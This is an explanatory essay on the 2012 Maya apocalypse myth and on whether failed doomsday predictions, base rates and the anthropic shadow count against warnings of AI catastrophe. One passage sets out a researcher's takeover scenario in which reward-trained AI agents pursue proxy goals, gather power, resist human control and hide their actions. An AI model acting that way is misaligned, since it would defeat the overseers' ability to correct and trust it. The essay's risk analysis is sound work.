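# The 2012 Maya apocalypse and the argument from failed doomsday predictions

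## What was the 2012 Maya apocalypse, and who believed in it?

The 2012 Maya apocalypse was a popular belief that the world would end on 21 December 2012, when a long period of the ancient Maya calendar ran out. The day passed without incident. Some people now cite it, along with many other failed doomsdays, as a reason to discount AI catastrophe warnings, meaning claims that advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing or permanently disempowering humanity. Their argument depends on a base rate, which is how often claims of a given kind have proved true, or events of a given kind have happened, in the past. If a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks, and only two of the last ten such promises in the neighbourhood were kept, the base rate is 20%. Those ten jobs are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate. A different reference class, such as this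 builder's own jobs, could give a quite different number.

### The Long Count

The Maya, whose classic civilisation flourished in southern Mexico and northern Central America from about AD 250 to 900, kept several calendars at once. The 2012 date comes from the Long Count, a running tally of days from a starting point in 3114 BC. It works much like a car's odometer, except that most of the wheels turn over at 20:

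- 20 days make a uinal.
- 18 uinals make a tun, which is 18 × 20 = 360 days.
- 20 tuns make a kʼatun, which is 7,200 days.
- 20 kʼatuns make a bʼakʼtun, which is 144,000 days, or about 394 years.

Scholars write a Long Count date as five numbers with the largest unit first, so 8.3.2.10.15 means 8 bʼakʼtuns, 3 kʼatuns, 2 tuns, 10 uinals and 15 days. Thirteen bʼakʼtuns make 13 × 144,000 = 1,872,000 days, or about 5,125 years. Counted from 11 August 3114 BC, they finish on 21 December 2012, which is 13.0.0.0.0. (Some scholars line up the Maya and European calendars slightly differently and arrive at 23 December.)

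Shortly before the date arrived, David Stuart, a specialist in Maya writing at the University of Texas at Austin, rejected the idea that the count starts over each time it reaches 13. Stuart explained in *Bak'tuns and More Bak'tuns* (2012) that the bʼakʼtun after the thirteenth is the fourteenth, and that the numbers climb to 19 before the next larger unit turns over in AD 4772. The day after the supposed apocalypse was 13.0.0.0.1. A restart is a natural guess because Maya scribes also wrote the starting day in 3114 BC as 13.0.0.0.0, and the next bʼakʼtun to finish after it was number 1.

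### What Maya scribes wrote about the date

By 2012 scholars had identified two inscriptions that mention the end of the thirteenth bʼakʼtun. The better known is Tortuguero Monument 6, a seventh-century stone panel from Tabasco in Mexico. Most of it concerns a local king and the dedication of a building in January 669. Near the end, the scribe counts forward to the completion of the thirteenth bʼakʼtun. The text then has a verb meaning "it will happen", followed by a few damaged glyphs that include the name of Bolon Yokteʼ, an obscure god or group of gods.

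In 1996 Stuart and the archaeologist Stephen Houston suggested that this passage foretold the god's descent in 2012. Ten years later Stuart posted a quick translation to a mailing list under the label "Tortuguero Prophecy", and New Age websites eagerly took it up. Houston withdrew the reading in *What Will Not Happen in 2012* (2008). He had noticed other inscriptions in which the scribe mentions a future date and then returns to his own time. On an altar from Naranjo, in Guatemala, the scribe mentions a bʼakʼtun ending in AD 830 and then returns to a ruler scattering incense in 593. If Monument 6 follows the same pattern, its last glyphs describe the building dedication, not an event in 2012.

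In *More on Tortuguero's Monument 6 and the Prophecy that Wasn't*, Stuart (2011) came to accept this view and compared the inscription to a hypothetical one about baseball. If a New Yorker carved in stone that the Yankees had won the 1950 World Series fifty years before the year 2000, he would be linking a local victory to a round-numbered year, not predicting anything about 2000.

Two other specialists, Gronemeyer and MacLeod (2010), disagree. In *What Could Happen in 2012*, they read the damaged glyphs as an "investiture" of Bolon Yokteʼ, in which people would dress an image of the god in ritual clothing and perhaps carry it in procession. They think the people of Tortuguero intended this ceremony for 2012. The two readings differ on the grammatical subject of "it will happen". Houston and Stuart take it to be the calendar date just before the verb, so that the glyphs after the verb start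 a new statement about 669, whereas Gronemeyer and MacLeod take those later glyphs to be the subject. In the comments below Stuart's article, they added that his drawing omits a small sign, which makes it unlikely that the next word is the "and then" on which Houston's reading depends. The stone is badly worn, and the point may never be settled. It matters little for the apocalypse, since one reading describes a building dedication and the other a ceremony for a god's image. Gronemeyer and MacLeod call the date "certainly not the end of the Maya calendar".

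Archaeologists found the second inscription in April 2012, on a stairway at La Corona in Guatemala. It commemorates a visit in January 696 by the king of Calakmul, a great power that had lost a battle to its rival Tikal the year before. The king had celebrated the end of a thirteenth kʼatun in 692 and carried the title "13 kʼatun lord". The scribe linked this to the next date when a larger calendar unit would reach 13, thirteen centuries later in 2012. Marcello Canuto, who co-directed the excavation, told UT Austin News, in *Maya Scholar Deciphers Meaning of Newly Discovered Monument That Refers to 2012* (2012), that the Maya would have celebrated the date but made "no apocalyptic prophecies about it whatsoever".

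Better evidence that the Maya expected time to continue comes from Palenque, in southern Mexico, where a scribe calculated a date long after 2012. The scribe added 10.11.10.5.8 to 9.8.9.13.0, the day in AD 603 when King Kʼinich Janaabʼ Pakal was born. Carrying at 18 in the uinal place and at 20 in the others gives 1.0.0.0.0.8, which needs a sixth place above the bʼakʼtun and corresponds to 21 October 4772. On that day, the Maya's 52-year cycle of day names returns for the eightieth time to the day on which Pakal took the throne. The scribe would probably have had little reason to calculate this anniversary if the Maya expected the world to end 2,760 years earlier.

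The painted room at Xultún, in Guatemala, is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The room dates from the early ninth century, according to Maya Decipherment's *Xultun's Astronomical Tables* (2012), and its walls carry columns of figures for astronomical calculation, some of which span about 17 bʼakʼtuns, or 6,700 years. Anthony Aveni, one of the researchers, told HeraldNet, in *Ancient Mayan calendar notes go beyond 2012* (2012), that a number so big "at least suggests that time marches on". His colleague William Saturno went further in the National Geographic Society's *Painted ancient Maya numbers* (2012) and said that the Maya had predicted a world unchanged 7,000 years from now. The tables are weak support for that claim, because the figures are intervals, useful for working out cycles of the Moon and planets, and a scribe could use them without any view about the distant future.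 Few Maya books survived the Spanish conquest, so nobody can rule out a lost prophecy, but no known Maya text predicts the end of the world in 2012.

### How the prophecy was made

The idea of the apocalypse came from *The Maya*, a popular introductory textbook published in 1966 by Michael Coe, a respected archaeologist. Coe combined the Long Count with an Aztec tradition that four earlier eras had perished and that earthquakes would destroy the fifth, the present one. He reported "a suggestion" that each era lasted 13 bʼakʼtuns and that "Armageddon would overtake the degenerate peoples of the world" on the last day of the thirteenth. He miscalculated that day as 24 December 2011.

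Whitesides and Hoopes (2012), in *Seventies Dreams and 21st Century Realities*, trace the whole idea to this passage and attribute its wording to Cold War fears. Before Coe, the German scholar Ernst Förstemann had interpreted the last pages of a surviving Maya book in 1906 as a picture of the world's destruction by flood, and the archaeologist Sylvanus Morley had later embellished the account, but neither connected it with the thirteenth bʼakʼtun. Hoopes, in *A Critical History of 2012 Mythology*, therefore treats the prophecy as an accidental product of speculation by qualified academics, which other people interpreted in ways the academics had not foreseen.

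Others took up the idea in 1975. The novelist Frank Waters built an astrological chart on Coe's mistaken date. José Argüelles, an art historian, and the brothers Terence and Dennis McKenna wrote of a coming transformation in 2012, in books heavily influenced by psychedelic drugs. A television programme narrated by Rod Serling, of *The Twilight Zone*, suggested that extraterrestrials might return on Christmas Eve 2011. The famous date, 21 December 2012, first appeared in print in 1983, in an appendix to a later edition of Morley's textbook. Terence McKenna had by then derived an end date in November 2012 from the *I Ching*, a Chinese book of divination, and he changed it to 21 December to match.

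Most of these authors expected a change in human consciousness. The idea of a catastrophe, which Coe had mentioned in passing, reappeared on websites from 2001, then in cable television documentaries, and in 2009 in Roland Emmerich's disaster film *2012*. By February 2012, Whitesides and Hoopes counted more than 2,000 books on the date's significance, only four of them full treatments by academics.

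Since the inscriptions supply no means by which the world would end, promoters borrowed several, and astronomers had an answer to each:

- **Nibiru.** A hidden planet would strike the Earth or pass close by. The story began in 1995 with a claim to have received messages from aliens, and its proponents first expected the planet in May 2003. When nothing came, they moved the date to 2012. Astronomers replied that an object so large and so near would already be visible to anyone who looked up.
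- **Galactic alignment.** The Sun at the December solstice would line up with the centre of the Milky Way and expose the Earth to some destructive force. The Sun's solstice position does drift across the galaxy's midline, but so slowly that the Sun takes 36 years to move by its own width, and the closest match had come in 1998. The black hole at the galaxy's centre would have to be millions of times nearer to disturb the solar system.
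- **Solar storm.** A peak in the Sun's activity would devastate the planet. US government forecasters expected the peak in late 2013 or 2014 and thought it would be a weak one. Solar storms can damage satellites and communications, and a severe one missed the Earth by about nine days in July 2012, but it had no connection with the Maya date.
- **Pole shift.** The Earth's magnetic poles would suddenly swap places. Geologists estimate that a reversal takes between 1,000 and 10,000 years, and its causes lie inside the Earth, so a solar flare could not set one off.

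### How many people believed it

The best-known figures come from an Ipsos poll for Reuters, which surveyed 16,262 adults in 21 countries between 6 and 20 March 2012. The poll was online, with about 1,000 people in each of eleven countries and about 500 in each of the other ten, and Ipsos weighted the answers to match census data. Respondents were asked whether they agreed that the Maya calendar, which some people say "ends" in 2012, "marks the end of the world". *One in Seven (14%) Global Citizens Believe End of the World is* (Ipsos, 2012) reports that 10% agreed, 2% strongly and 8% somewhat, while 73% disagreed strongly. Agreement was highest in China, at 20%, followed by Turkey, Russia, Mexico, South Korea and Japan at 13% each. It was lowest in Germany and Indonesia, at 4%. Across all the countries, 8% agreed that they had felt anxiety or fear because the world was going to end in 2012.

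The 10% who agreed did not necessarily expect to die in December, since a person could accept the statement as a description of what the calendar means to the Maya. The answer scale in Ipsos' *Mayan Prophecy* (2012) ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" with no middle option, so someone with no opinion had to lean one way or skip the question. Ipsos also asked whether people agreed that the world would end during 2012, which would have been a better measure, but its press release gives no result for it. Belief in the Maya date also differed from a general expectation of doom. In Indonesia, 19% thought the world would end in their lifetime, nearly five times as many as accepted the Maya version. The 2% who agreed strongly are probably a better guide to the number of convinced believers, though even they risked nothing by agreeing.

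A study of a different doomsday prediction used real money to measure belief. Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, had predicted that the Rapture, in which God takes the saved up to heaven, would happen on 21 May 2011. In the two weeks before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, approached people leaving Camping's Bible study. They asked each person for the smallest payment, up to $500, that they would accept in four weeks instead of $5 at once. A draw then decided whether the choice would be carried out. The comparison group came from a Seventh-day Adventist church, whose members also expect a Judgment Day but set no date for it.

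Half of the 29 Adventists would wait for $7 or less. Of Camping's 23 followers, all but one preferred $5 now to any amount on offer after the date, and the exception held out for $200. The researchers turned these answers into a degree of belief. If *p* is a person's probability that the world will carry on, and *d* is how much a dollar in four weeks is worth to them today, then a later payment *V* is just as good as $5 now when

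5 = *d* × *p* × *V*.

The Adventists' typical answer of $7 gives *d* = 5/7, or about 0.71. With *V* = 500, the equation then gives *p* = 0.014, so the typical follower was at least 98.6% sure of the Rapture. The calculation assumes that both groups were equally patient and did not mind risk. The sample was small and drawn from the core of the movement, so it cannot show how many of Camping's wider audience shared this certainty. But these followers were sincere, and Ipsos had no comparable way to check the sincerity of its 10%.

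Camping's followers also held on to their belief after the predicted hour passed by revising the time. Augenblick and colleagues found that members of the followers' internet forum proposed midnight in Jerusalem instead, and when that passed, someone pointed out that they had forgotten daylight saving time. The revisions continued until 23 May, when Camping announced that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place after all.

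### What happened in December

Some people were frightened enough to act on the prediction or ask for help. David Morrison, a NASA astronomer who answered questions from the public, received thousands about 2012, including some from teenagers considering suicide. In China, police detained hundreds of members of the Church of Almighty God, a banned Christian sect, for spreading the doomsday message.

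The French village of Bugarach became famous because of a rumour that its mountain would offer refuge. Whitesides and Hoopes, writing before 21 December 2012, described a large influx of believers, a mayor who had asked for military support, and a French organisation that feared mass suicides. When the day came, police closed the mountain, and reporters in the village far outnumbered believers. In Mexico and Guatemala, crowds gathered among the ruins of Chichén Itzá and Tikal to celebrate the new bʼakʼtun.

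## How do failed doomsdays become an argument against AI warnings?

Fourteen years after the Maya date passed, the people warning of a global catastrophe include senior figures at the companies building advanced AI. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger thought current risks were low and had in mind a future without proper safeguards. Two months later Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance that AI misalignment would end normal life within a year at "maybe 20%". *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes both men.

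Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, raised his estimate over the same period. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three, which he called subjective beliefs. By mid-November he thought the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). One of his reasons was that AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, put the chance that everyone dies at about 50%.

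These percentages refer to different events. Hubinger and Irving mean human extinction. Christiano means a loss of control, after which he thinks most people could die. Shlegeris includes death and enslavement, but also collateral damage such as a major war, which many people might survive.

Christiano's statement also describes how the catastrophe would happen. First, AI systems take over the work of AI research. As the systems improve, they get better at that research, and within six months this loop could produce more progress in algorithms than the previous decade did. Meanwhile, companies train AI agents by rewarding them for scoring well on tasks. Such an agent might learn to pursue goals that merely coincided with high scores, and to gather power, resist human control and hide what it had done. If a system like this became far more capable than any human, Christiano expects that people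 would permanently lose control of it.

### The argument from past failures

The argument from failed doomsdays sets all this detail aside and looks only at what kind of claim it is. In May 2022 one critic compared AI warnings to a man who announces that God is coming to Earth, perhaps in 20 years and perhaps in 200. If people prepare, they will have heaven on earth, and if they do not, they will die or suffer something worse. Step by step, the argument runs:

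1. AI catastrophe warnings have the form "a godlike being is coming, possibly soon; prepare or perish".
2. People have made many claims of this form.
3. All of them so far have been false.
4. The past record of a type of claim is a good guide to whether the next one is true.
5. So AI catastrophe warnings deserve almost no weight.

The critic also rejected the appeal to experts who take the danger seriously, arguing that most of them belong to the community that makes the claim or to neighbouring ones, and that people who deferred to the equivalent authorities in earlier cases were misled.

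But the critic acknowledged that other people might reasonably choose a different reference class or have reasons specific to AI for expecting trouble, and did not try to refute those reasons. The critic later added that the resemblance should not make anyone complacent. People from cultures shaped by Judaism, Christianity or Islam may express their hopes and fears about AI in messianic language, which would explain the resemblance whether or not the danger is real.

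Newspaper columnists make the argument more casually. The headline of the Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026), published in October, calls "the end of the world is nigh" one of humanity's oldest catch cries, and the line beneath it reads "Dire predictions have accompanied every so-called dangerous advance". In an April column in the same series, *In a Word ... Doom*, McGarry (2026) reasoned that since people had survived radio, the car, the gramophone and television, they would survive AI. Most of McGarry's examples are weak precedents. A panellist who complained in 1952 that radio had "reduced people to a moronic state" was not predicting extinction. The politician Seán MacBride came closer when he warned that fast news would probably lead to a war that destroyed the human race, but he gave no date, so his prediction has not strictly failed. A later section considers whether alarms about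 technology belong in the same reference class as religious prophecies.

Thelot (2026) goes further in *The AI Apocalypse*, which starts from a Wikipedia list of more than 200 failed dates for the end of the world and then fits AI warnings to a pattern common in religious prophecy, in which a corrupt world passes through disaster and rescue to a utopia. Because of this similarity, Thelot thinks the warnings should matter less to policy and are more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties. But true warnings can fit the pattern too. Thelot's own non-religious example is an asteroid that scientists deflect at the last second, and asteroids do hit the Earth. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) also places AI in a long run of technological apocalypses that never came, but accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately.

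The Maya date plays only a small part in the argument against AI warnings. Thelot and McGarry do not mention it, and neither does the 2022 critic. Scott Gardner, in a humorous column about AI doom, gives "the Mayan calendar fiasco of 2012" half a sentence. National Review's *Happy Ten Years Since the End of the World* (2022) treats 2012 as one more failed prophecy but draws no lesson about AI from it, and even includes self-replicating robots among the many threats to civilisation. The date is one entry in a long list of failed predictions, and its importance to the argument depends on how much each entry counts.

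### Putting a number on the record

The rule of succession, a formula from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns a run of failures into a probability. Suppose that claims of a certain kind come true at some fixed rate *p*, which nobody knows, and that before looking at any cases you think every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. You then see *n* claims fail and none succeed. A rate of *p* would produce that run with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so low rates now look more likely than high ones. Averaging *p* over all the rates, with these probabilities as weights, gives the chance that the next claim is true:

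∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. For the 200 failures on Wikipedia's list, the result is 1/202, or about 0.5%.

Applying this to AI requires treating the warnings like the prophecies on the list. A prophecy goes on the list when its date passes and the world is still there. Hubinger's estimate is harder to score, because if the chance of extinction really is a little over 10%, humanity will probably survive anyway. The 0.5% therefore applies to a blunter claim, that AI *will* kill or permanently disempower humanity.

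The formula also treats all 200 failures as independent, but many are not. If a preacher calculates the date of the Last Judgment from the Bible, and a follower repeats the calculation with one figure corrected, the second failure adds very little information. Thelot notes that most entries on the list come from the Jewish, Christian and Muslim traditions. Suppose, for illustration, that all 200 are versions of five independent ideas. Then *n* is 5, and the chance that the next claim is true rises to 1/7, or about 14%. This is higher than the 10% in Hubinger's warning, even before considering any evidence about AI.

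The Maya date shows how hard it is to decide what counts as one failure. Its promoters proposed four mechanisms, including a hidden planet and a solar storm. The date for all four came from the same misunderstanding of a calendar, which is a reason to count 2012 once. But a solar storm could have struck whether or not the hidden planet existed, so one could instead count five failures, one for each mechanism and one for the calendar prophecy itself. Someone who had never heard of any other doomsday prediction would get 1/3 from the first count and 1/7 from the second. Postponements cause the same difficulty. The hidden planet was first due in May 2003, so it might count as two failures, but few people would count another failure when Harold Camping's followers adjusted the predicted time of the Rapture for daylight saving time.

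A second weakness is the assumption that every success rate was equally likely at the start. With no past cases, *n* is 0 and the formula gives 1/2, so the first person ever to predict the end of the world would have had an even chance of being right. Even after 200 failures, the assumption implies a 50% chance that at least one of the *next* 200 prophecies will come true, which hardly anyone believes.

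A more sceptical person might start at 1%, which has the same effect as adding 98 imaginary failures to the record. The formula then becomes 1/(*n* + 100). Two hundred real failures give 1/300, or 0.3%, and five give 1/105, or just under 1%. The choice between 5 and 200 now matters much less, because most of the scepticism comes from the starting estimate. That estimate needs its own justification, such as the reasonable thought that very few things could kill everyone on Earth.

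Neither version reaches a probability of zero. Even 10,000 failures would leave a chance of 1/10,002 under Laplace's rule. A person would get zero only if they were certain from the start that no such claim could be true, and then no evidence could change their mind.

The result is the chance that the next claim of a certain kind is true. This differs from the chance that the world will end, because a catastrophe can happen without anyone having predicted it. If an undetected comet struck tomorrow, all 200 prophecies would still be false. The record may also be biased because only survivors can compile it. The next section examines this possible bias, called the anthropic shadow.

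### Combining the record with evidence

A base rate is a starting point, and evidence about the particular case can raise or lower it. The calculation is easiest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1/202 is the same as odds of 1 to 201. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To combine them, multiply:

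new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio.

Christiano cites recent incidents as signs that AI agents may work against human control. If such incidents are 20 times more probable in a world heading for an AI catastrophe than in one that is not, the odds rise from 1:201 to 20:201, a probability of 20/221, or about 9%. Nobody has measured this ratio, and 20 is only an example. If similar incidents would be almost as common while engineers were learning to make AI safe, the ratio would be close to 1 and the incidents would barely change the odds.

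The same evidence leads to very different conclusions from the different starting points:

| Starting assumption | Failures counted | Starting chance | Chance after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every success rate equally likely | 200 | 0.5% | 9% |
| Every success rate equally likely | 5 | 14% | 77% |
| 1% before any failures | 200 | 0.3% | 6% |
| 1% before any failures | 5 | 1% | 16% |

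If two pieces of evidence are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 20, their combined ratio is 400. With prior odds of 1 to 201, that gives a probability of about 67%. Ten researchers who read each other's work and reach the same conclusion do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence, just as ten copies of one prophecy are not ten separate failed predictions.

Sincere conviction has a likelihood ratio near 1 whatever the claim. Camping's followers were plainly sincere, and they were wrong, so the sincerity of AI researchers shows little by itself. Their technical knowledge is better evidence, but Dellinger (2026) gives a reason for caution in *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*. Some of the researchers work for nonprofits that need donations, and urgency helps raise money.

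Evidence can also lower the odds, as the astronomers' answers did before 21 December 2012. People could dismiss the Maya apocalypse by checking the claim itself, without relying on the failure of earlier prophecies.

If all its premises hold, the argument gives warnings of AI catastrophe a low starting probability, perhaps 1 in 200 or 1 in 300, but does not refute them. The critic's conclusion that they deserve almost no weight also requires the evidence specific to AI to be too weak to raise that probability much, and a list of failed prophecies contains no information about that. Thelot's conclusion about policy needs more support too, since a 0.5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 40 million deaths on average. However, the same calculation would apply to the next prophet who uses the Bible to date the end of the world, which is a good reason to doubt that one base rate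 fits both kinds of warning.

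## Would we see a record of failures even if the dangers had been real?

The list of failed doomsdays might look much the same even if some of the dangers had been real. In a reply to the 2022 critic, one blogger pointed out that people can call a doomsday preacher wrong only if they survive. On this view, preachers might often be right in worlds where nobody is left to say so. *Memetic Judo #1*, a collection of replies to people who dismiss AI warnings as doomsday prophecy, similarly argues that a prediction of human extinction can come true only once, and that nobody would be left to record it.

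### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named this idea and gave a formula for it in *Anthropic Shadow*. The anthropic shadow is a proposed selection effect, a distortion that arises because people can observe only some of the relevant cases. If the proposal is right, survivors see fewer past catastrophes than the true risk would produce.

Suppose that a giant volcanic eruption has probability *P* in some period, and that people survive it with probability *Q*. There are three possible outcomes:

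- No eruption happens, with probability 1 − *P*.
- An eruption happens and people survive it, with probability *PQ*.
- An eruption happens and kills everyone, with probability *P*(1 − *Q*).

Only the first two leave anyone to look back. Among survivors, the chance of finding an eruption in the past is therefore

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

Suppose the probability of an eruption (*P*) and the probability that people survive one (*Q*) are both 0.1, and imagine 1,000 worlds. In 900 of them there is no eruption. The other 100 have one, and people survive in 10 of those. That leaves 910 worlds with people, and 10 of these, or about 1.1%, have an eruption in their past. A geologist who took 1.1% for the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of about nine.

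Ćirković and colleagues use *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1, which gives a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so they conclude that history can give no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. They apply the idea to poorly understood hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. These include asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares. Human-made dangers are mostly outside the paper's scope because the deep past contains few statistics about them.

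### Why survival is evidence of safety

The formula correctly describes what survivors would find if the risk were already known. Estimating an unknown risk is different because survival is also evidence of how large the risk is.

Suppose 1,000 dangerous worlds each face ten separate 10% risks of extinction, and 1,000 safe worlds face none. In every world, a prophet announces the end ten times. Each dangerous world has a 0.9¹⁰ chance of surviving, so about 349 of them remain, along with all the safe ones. Survivors in both kinds of world remember ten failed prophecies and no catastrophe. But more safe worlds survive, so if the worlds have equal populations, a random survivor is about 2.9 times as likely to live in a safe world as in a dangerous one.

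The strength of this evidence depends on the size and number of the risks. If each risk had been 1%, about 904 dangerous worlds would have survived, and the ratio would be only 1.1. If there had been 200 risks of 10%, fewer than one dangerous world in a billion would have survived. A long record is therefore strong evidence against large risks but weak evidence against a few small ones.

Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, applies this to nuclear war. Someone in October 1962 might guess that the Cuban missile crisis had a 25% chance of escalating and that such a crisis has a 4% chance of occurring in any year, which together give a 1% annual risk. Sixty-two years without a nuclear war should lower that estimate, but how far depends on how firmly the person held it. If 1% was the average of a wide spread of possible values, the estimate falls to about 0.64%. If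 the person was nearly certain of 1%, it falls only to 0.986%. Dynomight's calculation would be the same for a danger that was not fatal, such as having to go home from a dinner party.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas gives the fullest criticism of the shadow in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Long survival suggests that potentially fatal eruptions are rare. But given that people have survived, the eruptions they find suggest a true rate higher than the observed one. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a good guide to the true rate if the record is long enough.

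Numbers make the cancellation easier to see. Suppose geologists find one eruption in eleven periods, and *Q* is 0.1. Multiplying the observed rate by 5.5 would give a true rate of one half. But with a rate of one half, the chance of exactly one eruption in eleven periods, and of surviving it, is

11 × (1/2)¹¹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.05%.

With a rate of 1/11, it is

11 × (1/11) × (10/11)¹⁰ × 0.1 ≈ 3.9%.

The lower rate makes the evidence about 72 times as probable. The 0.1 chance of surviving the eruption appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The factor of 5.5 applies to a different question, which is how many eruptions a survivor should expect to find if the true rate is already known to be one half.

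Thomas also imagines two people, Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, who study the same record of eruptions on Earth. Jill would exist even if an eruption had wiped out life on Earth, so she can treat Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack has the same information about Earth. The only relevant difference in what they know is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change an estimate of volcanic risk. Thomas acknowledges that one step is controversial, the assumption that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations even when those chances affect how many people will ever live.

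### The assumption that would save the shadow

The anthropic shadow keeps its full strength only if we don't count our survival as evidence that the world is safe. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford (2022) identifies an assumption that would rule out this evidence, which is that our existence was guaranteed. If we were certain to be here whether the world was safe or dangerous, being here would not be evidence for either.

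Crisford tests this assumption with a game of Russian roulette. You choose at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive. If your survival carries no information, you should not care which gun you use for the second round. But keeping the same gun gives you about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while switching guarantees that you use the dangerous gun once and lowers that chance to about 1 in 1,000. If you want to live, you should therefore treat surviving the first round as evidence that you chose the safer gun.

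Philosophers have proposed more careful rules for reasoning about one's own existence. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes the two best known. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence supports theories that make it more probable, which tends to favour theories with more people. Under the self-sampling assumption, you take your existence as given and reason as though you were a random member of some group of observers. Even the self-sampling assumption does not support the anthropic shadow in the simplest case.

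Suppose there is only one world, and a fair coin decides whether it is safe or faces the ten 10% risks. One generation lives before the risks, and an equally large one lives after them if humanity survives. In a safe world, a random person has a 1/2 chance of belonging to the later generation. In a dangerous world, the later generation exists with probability 0.349, so the chance is half of that, about 0.17. Finding yourself in the later generation favours safety by the same factor of 2.9. Under the self-sampling rule, you were certain to exist, but you could have been someone who lived before the danger. The self-indication assumption gives the same answer, because the expected size of the later generation is 2.9 times as large in a safe world.

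The shadow can return if there are many inhabited planets. Suppose there are 1,000, and either all are safe or all are dangerous. Either way, some people would almost certainly be alive after the ten risks. If you count yourself as a random member of that group alone, your survival is no longer evidence of whether the planets are safe. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* defends a similar conclusion, that if there are many worlds, people cannot infer nuclear stability from the absence of a nuclear war. It compares this to a familiar argument about physics, that many universes would explain, without a designer, why the laws of nature suit life.

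This rescue depends on a very particular choice of group. Crisford asks what it would mean for an alien to live at the same point in history as us. It could mean that the alien's planet is 4.5 billion years old, or that its ancestors have used language for 100,000 years, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either. If the group also includes everyone who lived before the risks, survival becomes evidence again. Half of all people in the safe universe belong to the later generation, compared with 349 out of every 1,349 in the dangerous one. The ratio is therefore about 1.9, which is weaker evidence for safety than 2.9 but still favours it.

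The anthropic shadow argument therefore depends on both many inhabited planets and a narrow group of observers that is hard to define or justify. If either is missing, the failed prophecies keep their value as evidence against large risks of extinction.

### Evidence that survival cannot hide

Some evidence avoids this dispute. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for an upper limit on the rate of natural catastrophes without treating Earth's survival as evidence. They considered events that would permanently sterilise or destroy a planet, including a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and give no warning.

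Their method uses the date of Earth's formation. If such events were frequent, few regions of space would last long enough for late-forming planets to produce observers, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed relatively late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied the estimated rate of planet formation at each time *t* by e^(−*t*/*τ*), the chance of escaping catastrophe until then, where *τ* is the average time between catastrophes. They found that if *τ* were less than 1.1 billion years, the chance of a formation date as late as Earth's, or later, would be less than 0.1%. Such catastrophes therefore happen, on average, at most about once in a billion years.

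Thomas thinks this method wastes evidence to avoid a bias that doesn't exist. At 95% confidence, Earth's formation date puts *τ* above 2.5 billion years. Using the whole history, including our survival, raises this lower limit to 4.5 billion years.

Neither figure applies to AI. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude disasters that require someone to develop a certain technology first, such as engineered microbes. They make an exception for particle accelerators, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature at least 1,000 times as often. If the natural collisions destroy a planet at most once in a billion years, accelerators add a risk of at most one in a trillion per year. Nothing similar to advanced AI has been occurring in nature for billions of years, so we cannot infer from the Earth's age that advanced AI is safe.

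The 2012 prophecy was much easier to check. Ćirković and colleagues note that the shadow barely affects estimates of the danger from passing stars and black holes, because astronomers can study those directly instead of relying on Earth's history. The same applies to Nibiru, the hidden planet that was supposed to arrive in December. If 1,000 worlds had been about to collide with such a planet, people on all 1,000 would still have been alive to see it coming, and no such planet appeared in our sky before the date. Extreme solar flares are among the hazards that the shadow might affect, so the absence of a fatal one in Earth's past is less conclusive, but that uncertainty gives no reason to expect one on a date taken from the Maya calendar.

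Many religious prophecies also describe an event that would leave witnesses. If Harold Camping's Rapture had happened on 21 May 2011, billions of people would have remained on Earth to report that he was right. A lack of survivors therefore cannot explain why nobody has recorded a successful Rapture. The same reasoning applies to AI warnings about a permanent loss of human control, which some people could live to describe.

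Near misses also leave evidence, because a danger that can kill everyone will often kill only some people. If each of the past ten centuries had a 50% chance of a disaster that humanity had a 50% chance of surviving, then by the formula above, survivors would find such a disaster in one century out of three on average. Only (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, of surviving worlds would have no such disaster on record. A clean record would therefore be strong evidence against this danger, even for someone who didn't count survival itself as evidence.

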